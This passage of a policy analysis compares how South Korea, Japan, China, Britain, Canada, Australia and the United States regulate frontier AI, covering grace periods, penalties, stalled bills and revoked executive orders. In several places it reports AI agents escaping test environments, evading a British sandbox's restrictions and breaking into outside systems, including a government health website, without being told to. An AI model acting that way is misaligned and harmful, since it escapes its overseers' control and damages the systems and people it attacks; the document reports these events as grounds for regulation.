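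The ministry described these as the world's first legal safety obligations for frontier AI. That claim is doubtful because the EU's duties for systemic-risk models had applied since August 2025.

### How long the grace period lasts

The Ministry of Science and ICT wrote the details in an enforcement decree. In its translated announcement, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, the ministry invited comments from 12 November to 22 December 2025 and promised a grace period of at least one year for fines. Some commenters wanted the duties themselves suspended. Two days after comments closed, the ministry refused and kept the decree largely as drafted, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025).

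Accounts differ on what else the ministry suspended. The Korea Herald reported that the ministry would not conduct fact-finding investigations or impose sanctions during the grace period. The US government's International Trade Administration describes an exception for serious social harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations. AlgeriaTech says that only the fines are on hold, and that the ministry can still investigate, demand data and order a company to suspend a dangerous service. Most likely, the ministry has all these powers in law but has chosen not to use most of them.

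If so, South Korea's grace period is safer than the EU's, which left the Commission unable to inspect frontier models. The Korean ministry can stop holding back as soon as something goes badly wrong, provided the Act covers the model involved.

Fines can begin on 22 January 2027 at the earliest. The ministry has said it may extend the grace period, depending on international standards and market conditions. The end date is therefore less certain than one set by statute, and companies have to persuade only one ministry to move it.

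Even after the grace period ends, the ministry can fine a company for failing to manage a model's risks only if the company ignores an order to correct the problem. It can also fine a company for refusing an inspection or failing to appoint a representative in Korea, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The maximum fine is 30 million won, only about a fiftieth of California's maximum for one violation, so a developer with something to hide might find it cheaper to refuse the inspection. An order to suspend a service would worry the developer more, because a company that wants to keep its Korean customers can't openly defy the ministry for long.

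### What South Korea has changed since

财闻's *韩国AI监管法规正式实施，AI产业迎来大考* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, says that the decree and supporting rules took effect on 21 July 2026. The original decree was due to take effect with the Act in January, so the July rules were probably later additions. They dealt with labels, managing high-impact AI, and support for industry, including preference in public procurement. None of the reported changes concerned the threshold for frontier models.

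In November the president's AI strategy committee set principles for future legislation. 김 (2026) reported in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that members of the current National Assembly had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous assembly's four years. The committee wants ministries to amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before they propose new ones, and to clarify companies' duties instead of adding to them. It made an exception for cases where misuse of AI starts to threaten people's lives, safety or basic rights and existing law is inadequate. A task force on superintelligence has until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the national AI plan.

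Ten days later Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the Korean firm Bae, Kim & Lee, complained that it was still unclear who owed which duties under the Act. 김's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (2026) reports that he also found too few procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims when an AI system acting on its own causes an accident. The ministry's support desk was supposed to settle questions about coverage during the grace period. If companies still can't tell by January whether the Act covers them, they will have a good argument for extending the grace period.

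### Japan's statute without penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act passed on 28 May 2025 and came fully into force on 1 September. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025) gives two reasons for the law: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many of its citizens were anxious about it. The Act set up a strategy headquarters made up of the whole cabinet and led by the prime minister, and required a national AI plan.

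Two articles deal with companies. Article 7 requires businesses to cooperate with government measures. Article 16 lets the government collect information, analyse cases in which improper use of AI has violated people's rights, and respond with "guidance, advice, information and other necessary measures". Neither article carries a penalty (日本時事新聞, *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案*, 2026). The outlet is small, but its report is based on the Cabinet Office's published papers.

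If a foreign developer's model helped criminals attack Japanese hospitals, the government could study the case, ask the developer for its test results and advise it to add safeguards. If the developer didn't answer, the government could ask again or criticise it in public. It could also act under another law if the developer had broken one, but the AI Promotion Act gives it no power to order a fix.

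Supporters of the law expected public pressure to be enough. Kyoko Yoshinaga of Keio University, who helped draft official guidelines on AI for business, said in Transformer's *Japan's unusual approach to AI policy* that Japanese companies often follow non-binding government directions and would not try to innovate under strict laws. Officials were more worried about companies avoiding AI than misusing it. A government survey had found that only 23.7% of Japanese companies planned to use AI proactively, compared with 39.2% in the United States and 48.5% in China.

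This reasoning fits a Japanese manufacturer that deals with the same ministry for decades, but it is much less convincing for a frontier developer in California, which has other governments to consider and less of a reputation to lose in Japan. Even in 2025, the law's defenders thought Japan might add sanctions later if companies did not cooperate.

### Why Japan changed its mind

More capable models prompted the first revision of Japan's AI plan, which the government published in draft in June 2026, six months after the cabinet adopted the plan. The draft called for stronger defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks and gave the Japan AI Safety Institute a larger role in evaluating advanced models. Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* (2026) links the update to models such as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic said could find and exploit thousands of unknown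 software flaws. The July break-ins happened too late to prompt the revision, but they probably hastened it.

A government working group began to review the law itself on 28 October. Some members thought Article 16 worked only in part. It applies to cases where someone's rights have already been violated, so officials may be unable to use it when a model merely looks dangerous. On 9 November, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told a conference on AI security that the government would revise the AI law and related rules.

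The group acknowledged in its 18 November outline that some companies had not cooperated with government inquiries under Article 16, 日本時事新聞 reported. The outline doesn't name the companies or the inquiries, so people outside government can't tell whether the companies were frontier developers. But it shows that the duty to cooperate failed in at least some cases within about a year of taking effect.

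The government's AI strategy panel presented a draft of the amendment on 27 November (Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* summarizes it). The amendment would cover only high-performance services that could cause widespread harm and have enough users in Japan. Their providers would have to block answers that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats, and report serious harm or a concrete risk of it. Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026) adds that the draft leaves the technical details to government guidelines, which officials could update as models change.

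In the hospital example, the government could now demand a report and penalise the developer for refusing. It would then recommend better safeguards. If the developer ignored the recommendation without good reason, the government could issue an order, and only breaking that order would bring another penalty. The outline calls this an indirect penalty because it does not punish the original failure. Some members had raised direct penalties and emergency orders as possibilities in October, but the outline rejected direct penalties for what companies do or fail to do in developing and using AI.

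The steps are reasonable for a fault a company can correct, but they are poorly suited to a single catastrophic failure because a careless developer risks no fine under this law until it has received a warning. They also take time, so the developer may have replaced the model before the order arrives.

The draft doesn't set a number of users, a performance threshold or a maximum fine. Nikkei, a Japanese business newspaper, reported that fines could reach 100 million yen, or about $627,000. That is about 31 times South Korea's maximum but still trivial for a company with billions in revenue. Officials also haven't decided whether they need the power to inspect companies' premises.

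Another gap, which could matter more, concerns unreleased models. The outline applies to companies that provide AI services, and the draft excludes services with no intended users in Japan. A model that escapes from an American laboratory before release would therefore seem to fall outside the law, even if it attacked a Japanese network. In October, one member of the working group had pointed out that no existing law covers models during development and testing.

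### Whose ideas are in the outline

NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave evidence to the working group a week before it produced the outline. Anthropic said that voluntary efforts were not enough and supported binding rules for developers of the most advanced models. Google advised against a rigid approach and against duties that apply before release. It wanted incident reports only when an AI system had actually caused serious harm in Japan. SB Intuitions worried that rules that did not cover foreign services would put the whole burden on Japanese companies.

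As companies had asked, the outline protects trade secrets, avoids duplicate reporting, aligns with foreign rules and covers foreign services. This may reflect industry influence, though members had themselves raised the point about foreign services in October, and avoiding duplicate reports does not benefit only companies. The outline also includes duties and penalties that officials had proposed before the hearing. Against Google's wishes, the November draft would require reports of a concrete risk as well as of actual harm.

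Japan's government plans to submit a bill to the ordinary session of parliament in 2027, after a public consultation. VOV's *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* reports that the government still has to agree the details with the parties in the governing coalition. In the meantime, companies do not have to answer the government's questions.

### China's rules for what reaches the public

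China's binding rules began with services offered to the public. The Interim Measures for generative AI services have applied to such services in mainland China since August 2023, and exempt research that stays inside a company. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. In practice this works much like a licence to launch. Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated content with both a visible notice and a hidden one in the file's metadata.

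Newer rules follow the same pattern. According to Baker Botts' *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (2026), the draft rules on human-like chatbots required a security assessment when a provider launched a service, changed its technology significantly, or reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. They also required content to conform to "core socialist values". The final rules took effect in July 2026, according to the South China Morning Post.

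These rules give the government much control over the content of public services. They also cover part of the risk from weapons, because a chatbot that told the public how to make one would break them. But a model can be very good at hacking, or able to copy itself to another computer, without producing any content the rules forbid.

China has dealt with those dangers mostly through guidance. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* notes that China's AI safety framework recognises the possibility that advanced AI could obtain resources, replicate itself and seek power. The framework carries no penalties. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through a government-supported industry alliance, among them a promise to test their models for dangerous behaviour. Companies can fail to keep such promises. Zhipu, for example, did not publish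 the safety framework it had committed to in Seoul.

### How China is extending its binding rules

AI agents are the clearest case of a severe risk moving from guidance to law. In May 2026 three Chinese agencies issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The government has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety.

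Chinese companies can usually choose whether to follow a recommended national standard, but they may not sell a product or service that falls short of a mandatory one. A mandatory standard therefore combines a technical standard and a binding rule in one document, whereas the EU needs a law, a standard and a formal link between them to get a similar result. Even with a mandatory standard, engineers still have to work out how to test whether an agent will stay under control.

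Broader legislation may follow. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's main planning agency, announced that the agency was speeding up legislation to supervise AI throughout a model's life. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* reports that he promised safety standards, regular reviews of the rules, transition periods for companies and trial schemes for particular industries. He also wants developers to disclose safety risks, incidents and security flaws. He gave no start date for these measures, and the transition periods would delay them further.

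China moved fastest on exports, proposing on 16 October to restrict transfers abroad of 23 AI technologies, including the weights of some of its largest models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft covers models trained on "important data" if they have at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and safety. A top-ten ranking doesn't go out of date as a compute threshold does, but competitors' releases can bring a developer under the rule or take it out.

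The draft was open for comment for a month, but companies had to register affected exports immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the export list, and argues that the government wants better data before it decides what to license. This sequence is similar to the one Bommasani and colleagues recommended for California, with compulsory disclosure before detailed rules.

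The Commerce Ministry said the controls were needed to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, but they also protect an industry in which China competes with the United States. They leave large safety gaps because they don't cover dangerous models that companies use only in China, or open-source technology that is already public. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a Chinese model of the size the draft describes, got around the restrictions of a British test environment.

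### What each government gained first

| | South Korea | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules in force | Safety, labelling and high-impact duties, since January 2026 | Duty to cooperate, since 2025 | Filing and security assessments since 2023; labels since 2025 |
| What the government gained early | Legal authority to investigate and give orders | Information from companies willing to share it | Control over which services reach the public |
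| What it postponed | Fines and most investigations | Orders and penalties | Binding tests for loss of control and similar risks |
| Next step | Grace period can end on 22 January 2027 | Bill in the 2027 parliamentary session | Mandatory standard for AI agents; wider legislation, without a date |

South Korea's suspended fines and Japan's lack of penalties have had much the same effect on companies so far. But if politicians do nothing more, South Korea can impose fines once its grace period ends, while Japan's law will remain without penalties until parliament passes another one. Companies that oppose penalties therefore have to lobby for a change in South Korea, while in Japan they only have to block new legislation.

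Under its approach, Japan's government has learned more than South Korea's about how companies behave. Japanese officials asked questions, some companies refused to answer, and those refusals became a reason for the new bill. The Korean ministry put off most investigations, so it has not yet tested whether companies would cooperate. It may find out only when it tries to enforce the Act, with a fine that gives companies little reason to cooperate. South Korea could follow Japan's example with little effort by sending developers voluntary questions before January and publishing how many replied.

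China has stronger powers than South Korea or Japan, but it has applied them mainly when a service reaches the public. The agents that attacked outside systems in July 2026 ran on models that were still being tested, so an assessment at launch would have come too late to stop them. Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, warned on 1 September about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. Rules covering a model's whole life would let Chinese regulators act before release, if developers told them what was happening in their laboratories.

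## Why promised laws did not arrive in the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia

Britain, Canada and Australia began with voluntary measures and said binding rules would follow, but none has passed the promised law. Australia dropped its plan in December 2025 and announced a different one eleven months later. Japan also began with voluntary measures but is drafting penalties, partly because some companies would not answer its government's questions.

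### Britain's missing second stage

The Conservative government's white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, gave existing regulators five principles to apply: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way for people to challenge decisions. A medical regulator would apply them to diagnostic software, for example, and a financial regulator to lending. The principles initially had no legal force. The government expected to add a statutory duty on regulators to have "due regard" to them once Parliament had time, but said it might not need to if regulators were already applying them well.

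Even with that duty, the plan would have bound regulators, not developers, and no regulator was responsible for companies training general-purpose models. In February 2024 the government accepted that every country would eventually need legislation on AI, but it first wanted to understand the risks better and be confident that voluntary measures and existing powers were not enough. It set no date for deciding whether those conditions had been met, and it lost the general election that July.

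Labour had promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Its first King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws, said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and the list of bills included none on AI. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the government's testing institute more independence.

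The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying the bill to stay in line with the new Trump administration. In June it reported that Kyle now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright, and that this bill would have to wait for the next King's Speech. Adding copyright tied a measure affecting a handful of developers to a bitter dispute between AI companies and the creative industries. Kyle changed jobs in September 2025, and work on compulsory testing before release lapsed. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, Labour had been in office for two years without introducing the bill.

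### What the AI Security Institute needs consent for

Without that bill, AISI remains a research body inside government, with expertise but no legal powers over developers. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), that it had more than a hundred technical experts.

AISI can do some of its work without a developer's cooperation. Its staff can download an open-weight model, pay to use a released model, publish their methods and brief ministers. They need the developer's consent to test a model before release, to use a version with its safeguards switched off, or to find out how the developer's own staff use the model. Testing without safeguards is especially useful because it shows what a thief or a skilled attacker could get the model to do.

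Suppose AISI finds that an unreleased model can take over a hospital's network, but the developer's own test puts the model below its danger threshold. AISI can explain its results to the company and warn ministers, but neither AISI nor the ministers can delay the release. If AISI makes the disagreement public, the company may not share its next model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when official and company assessments differ.

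More money for AISI helps only indirectly. It can pay for better tests, which may persuade companies that cooperating benefits them, but companies can still refuse. The October 2026 budget package included an extra £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI's annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

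Companies can also influence what outsiders publish. When the prime minister gave evidence to MPs, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe (transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne, 2026).

The committee wants its proposed regulator to be separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law. Ritchie and colleagues had already proposed a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development. Keeping the two bodies separate might encourage developers to speak openly to AISI's scientists, who could not fine them. But the regulator would rely on AISI's findings, so developers might soon become as guarded with AISI as with the regulator.

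### The Burnham government's reasons for waiting

AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for Burnham when he took office, according to a Financial Times comment quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026). That summer's containment failures increased the pressure to legislate. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which preserved the threat of legislation without committing ministers to a bill.

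Narayan argued around the same time that existing law already did much of what a new bill would do. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he told the Labour conference Britain had effectively banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could escape human control. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

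John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Developers can lawfully train on their own or licensed material. If they use other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but the developers are unlikely to have committed a crime. The law also has limited reach abroad. The picture agency Getty dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image model after accepting that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain. A more basic problem is that copyright is designed to protect authors, and a model trained entirely on licensed text could be just as good at hacking hospitals or power stations.

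Narayan made a better argument in his October speech. He said that before 1833, Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. That year Britain created a factory inspectorate, initially with four inspectors. On this view, a government should build expert institutions as well as pass laws, and AISI gives Britain a head start. But the 1833 inspectors got their powers, including the right to enter mills, from an Act of Parliament, whereas AISI has experts but no right of entry.

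He also said that openly distributed models make it impossible for a country to be an "isolated island". The government gave a similar reason for rejecting House of Lords amendments that would have let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems as a last resort. The Cabinet Office replied that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people developing or misusing systems elsewhere (Mondaq, 2026). This is a good argument against relying on a British shutdown power to control AI as a whole, but it is less persuasive for a dangerous system running in a British data centre, which an order could stop.

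A backbench MP, Alex Sobel, went further in September with a private member's bill to ban superintelligence and restrict the inputs needed to build it. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill. Such bills rarely become law without government support.

In his October speech, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but said he would not rely on law alone. Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats* reports that he urged companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. He was asking for less than companies had already promised in the Seoul commitments, where they agreed to hold back such models. The government also said it would examine how companies could identify and report near misses. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) connects that work to the Cyber Security and Resilience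 Bill, which was then before the Lords.

### An AI clause in a cyber bill

The government tabled an AI amendment to that bill on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow, so some details are still to come.

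Accounts differ on how much power the clause gives ministers. Smith argues that ministers could require developers to test their models and impose sanctions on those that refuse. The clause could cover a foreign developer as a critical supplier if, for example, a British energy company used its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. If both are right, the clause covers many companies but applies in few situations. On Miller's account, ministers could not use it to require routine testing before release, and companies would not have to report near misses. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked a minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

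Miller's firm works on AI security, so it could gain from stricter rules, while Smith worries that Britain will lose access to American and Chinese models if it regulates AI. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Those delays can do harm when defenders need the latest models to find software flaws. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot have caused the delays there, though it could add to them.

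### The committee's report and the reply so far

In its report of 18 November, the Commons committee rejected the idea that Britain must choose between safety and growth. It calculated from OECD productivity estimates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argued that people and businesses will not adopt AI they do not trust. The £400 billion is an estimate of what AI might add, and does not show how much of that depends on regulation. Still, small companies in particular may find it easier to buy an AI system if somebody else has checked it.

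The committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It listed ten gaps for ministers to fill, including the regulator's powers, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection, clearer liability and stronger safeguards for models that nobody can recall after release. The committee wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept, AISI to supply the technical evidence, and the regulator to enforce the ministers' decisions.

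By convention, the government has two months to reply to a committee report, so its formal response is due in mid-January 2027. Burnham gave MPs a partial answer on 30 November, three days after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He told the Liaison Committee that AI tools had enabled the attack (*Evidence from the Prime Minister*, 2026). He had also just received a letter in which AISI said it believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

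Burnham proposed four principles: humans should be able to detect and stop AI that goes wrong; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should check developers' work, perhaps from inside their laboratories; and AI should be used for good and kept from bad actors. Byrne told him that these were similar to many of the committee's own principles. But Burnham presented his as the basis for an international agreement, while the committee also wanted a British law. Burnham hopes that the G20 group of large economies will sign a "Manchester Compact" at a summit in November 2027.

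10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* asks companies to be transparent and offers them optional help from AISI with independent evaluation. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports that he acknowledged the existing approach might not always be enough. If ministers wait for the compact before drafting a bill, they will start more than three years after the promise in the 2024 King's Speech.

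### Canada's bridge to a bill that died

Canada proposed a law before it had a voluntary code. In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of a larger bill that would also have rewritten privacy law. Companies responsible for "high-impact" systems would have had to assess and reduce risks, keep records and report serious harm. A minister could have ordered an audit, or ordered a company to stop using a system that posed a serious and imminent risk. The maximum fine for the worst offences was C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher.

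ChatGPT appeared five months later. AIDA had left the meaning of "high-impact" to future regulations and had no specific duties for general-purpose models, so in November 2023 the government proposed extensive amendments to add them. The government also expected to spend about two years writing regulations after Parliament passed the bill, which meant the duties would not start before 2025.

In September 2023 the Canadian government published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, with measures for companies to follow until regulation under the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) took over. Signatories such as Cohere, BlackBerry and Telus agreed to assess risks, test their systems, monitor them after release and help people recognise AI-generated content. The code had no regulator, and the government assumed that AIDA would provide one.

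A Commons committee spent much of 2024 on the privacy half of the bill and never finished its work on AIDA. On 6 January 2025 Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament was suspended, which ended every unfinished bill. The Liberals won the April election under Mark Carney and could have reintroduced AIDA. Instead, the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June 2025 that Canada would avoid "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and focus on the economic benefits. He expected privacy legislation to come first.

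Solomon's position had some merit, since dropping a flawed bill can be better than passing it. Critics had complained since 2022 that the government wrote AIDA with little public consultation, left its main term undefined, and put enforcement in the same ministry that promoted the industry. Canada could also use existing laws. The federal privacy commissioner, for instance, began investigating OpenAI in 2023 under the privacy statute. That law covers misuse of personal data but gives the commissioner little reason to test whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

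Canada set up an AI safety research institute in November 2024 but has still not passed a replacement for AIDA. The voluntary code has outlasted the bill it was meant to precede, and companies still face no AI-specific penalty for ignoring the code.

### Australia's matching standard

Australia designed its voluntary stage more carefully. In January 2024 the government said that existing laws did not adequately prevent AI harms. That September it published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten "guardrails", such as testing a system, keeping records and letting people challenge its decisions. On the same day it proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses and for the most capable general-purpose models.

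Nine of the ten voluntary guardrails were essentially the same as the proposed mandatory ones, so a company that followed the voluntary standard would have done most of the work of complying by the time a law arrived. The tenth voluntary guardrail was about consulting the people an AI system affects, while the tenth mandatory one would have required companies to show that they complied with the others. Businesses could therefore learn how to meet the duties before they had to prove compliance.

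The Australian government had not decided how to make the guardrails binding and set no date for deciding. It asked the public whether to amend laws sector by sector, pass a framework law that would amend existing ones, or write a single AI Act. Labor won the May 2025 election with a larger majority, but Ed Husic, the minister behind the proposal, lost his cabinet post.

In August the Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the government on the economy, recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until officials had finished looking for gaps in existing law. It estimated that AI could add about A$116 billion to the economy over ten years and wanted AI-specific regulation to be a last resort. In October, new guidance condensed the ten voluntary guardrails into six practices. In the National AI Plan of 2 December 2025, the government dropped the proposed standalone mandatory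 guardrails and said it would rely on existing laws and regulators, supported by a new AI safety institute.

The commission's argument is sensible for many uses of AI. If a bank's software misleads customers, consumer law already applies, and a second law could add costs without adding protection. Industry regulators also know more about the products in their industries than a new AI office would. But the argument does not address the government's own complaint, made in January 2024, that existing laws mostly act after harm has occurred.

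An OpenAI agent's breach of a government health website, which became public in September 2026, also tested the argument. Computer-crime laws in Australia and Britain mainly target people who knowingly gain unauthorised access. If an agent breaks in without being told to, prosecutors may struggle to find a person who had the necessary knowledge. The 2024 guardrails might not have prevented the breach either, because the model was still in training.

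On 10 November 2026 the government announced its plan for mandatory duties on frontier developers. A parliamentary inquiry also took place that autumn, so it is unclear from the timing alone how much the breach, the inquiry and foreign examples each contributed. The new plan is narrower than the old one, which would also have covered high-risk uses such as software that screens job applicants. The plan still needs Parliament's approval.

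### Four explanations for the stalled laws

All three governments cited economic growth, apparently sincerely, but they wanted growth just as much when they promised the laws. The British white paper that promised a statutory duty had "pro-innovation" in its title. Growth explains the retreat from broad rules better than the delay over frontier rules, because broad rules would have affected thousands of local businesses. Labour's promise concerned a "handful of companies", most of them foreign, and the main economic risk to Britain of regulating them was delayed access to their models.

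American pressure probably made delay more attractive, but it did not make a law impossible. There is some evidence of its influence in Britain, where the Guardian's report linked the delay directly to the Trump administration. Canada's bill died two weeks before Trump returned to office, so American pressure cannot explain its failure, though it may have discouraged Canada from trying again. The Australian government was willing to annoy American technology companies over other issues. Its ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect eight days after it dropped the AI guardrails, and Britain has since announced a similar ban. Australia also announced its frontier duties while Trump was still dismissing the need for guardrails.

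Elections mattered most in Canada, where the suspension of Parliament ended the bill. Even there, Parliament had already had two and a half years to pass it, and the same party returned to power. In Australia the government changed its mind after winning re-election, and in Britain the election brought in a party that had promised a stronger law. Changes of minister fit the pattern better than elections do. Kyle, Husic and Canada's François-Philippe Champagne each championed a plan, and their successors had not personally promised to carry it out. Britain has also moved responsibilities between departments, and by October 2026 its AI minister was working from the Cabinet Office.

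South Korea faced many of the same pressures, since it also wanted a larger AI industry and depended on trade with the United States. Its legislature passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, less than two weeks after impeaching the president. The country then elected a president from the opposition, but the Act still took effect in January 2026 because the start date was already in law. Canada's political upheaval was milder, but it killed a bill that Parliament had not yet passed.

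None of the British, Canadian or Australian plans had a date by which binding rules would start unless somebody stopped them.

| Plan | What had to happen before the rules became binding | Latest start date |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2023 | The government judges that regulators need a duty, and Parliament has time | None |
| UK, 2024 | Ministers write and introduce a bill | None |
| Canada, 2023 | Parliament passes AIDA, and officials spend about two years on regulations | None; not before 2025 |
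| Australia, 2024 | Ministers choose a type of law, then pass it | None |

Without a deadline, a government can fail to pass a law even if nobody decides against it. If it has a one-in-four chance each year of finding time for a bill, the chance that it still has no law after three years is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. Each new minister, consultation or trade negotiation gives the government another reason to wait.

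The EU postponed its high-risk duties even though the law set a start date, but legislators had to propose, debate and pass an amendment in public before that date. British ministers could delay by doing nothing. A government that isn't ready to write detailed rules could still pass a short law making its voluntary testing agreements binding on a fixed date unless Parliament votes to change it.

Australia's new plan has no start date either, and a federal election is due by 2028.

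## How the United States federal government withdrew binding rules

Britain, Canada and Australia never passed the laws they promised, but the United States federal government had a binding rule for frontier developers for almost fifteen months before revoking it. Since January 2025 it has relied on voluntary testing and tried to stop states from writing their own rules. In 2026 some leading developers joined members of Congress in asking for a federal statute.

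### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president steer industry for national defence and demand information from companies. The order required companies to report to the Commerce Department if they were training or planning to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

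The company had to describe the training, say who held the model's weights and how it protected them, and hand over the results of its red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power. None of this required a company to make a model safer. If testers found that a model could help design a weapon, the developer had to report the result but could still release the model.

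In September 2024, Commerce proposed a regulation that would have made these reports quarterly. It had not finalized the regulation when President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists the order as defunct.

The government lost its right to advance notice of large training runs and to the results of companies' own tests. The reporting requirement had applied to every company training a model above 10^26 operations, including companies reluctant to deal with officials. Probably few models had crossed that threshold by then, but more did over the next two years, so the loss grew.

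The federal government continued to test models by voluntary agreement after it withdrew binding rules. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute examine their models before release. The Trump administration kept the institute, renamed it CAISI in June 2025, and later signed up Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements go further than the old reporting duty in one respect, because government scientists can test a model themselves instead of reading the developer's account. But a company can decline to sign, and officials then have no legal claim to the results.

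An executive order is an instruction from a president to the agencies, so the next president can cancel it with a signature. An agency that wants to repeal a finished regulation normally has to publish its plan, invite comments and give reasons that a court can review. Repealing a statute takes a vote in both chambers of Congress. Biden chose an executive order, the quickest of the three to issue and to undo. That choice also meant relying on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, which left the rule open to the objection that Congress never meant the act to cover AI research. No court had settled that question before his successor revoked the order. A later president could reissue the order as long as Congress keeps renewing the act.

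### Removing barriers

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed another telling officials to find and undo whatever agencies had done under it. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) writes that this gave American companies a relatively free hand to speed up development. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. It also suggested steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules.

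In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. California passed SB 53 that September, and in December the president tried to achieve part of the moratorium's aim by executive order.

### The order against state AI laws

The White House order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes three objections to state laws: fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, particularly for start-ups; some states push developers to build ideological bias into their models (the order cites a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination); and some laws reach beyond state borders. In the accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump calls for "one Federal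 Standard instead of a patchwork" and warns that China will otherwise catch up.

A president cannot cancel a state law. Pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law, needs a statute or a regulation that a statute authorises. The order therefore uses indirect means:

- The attorney general sets up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department lists the laws it considers onerous, and states on the list lose access to leftover money from a federal broadband programme.
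- Other agencies consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
- The communications regulator considers a federal disclosure standard for AI, and the FTC explains when its ban on deception overrides state rules on what a model may say.
- White House advisers draft a bill to pre-empt state AI laws, with exceptions such as child safety and states' own purchases of AI.

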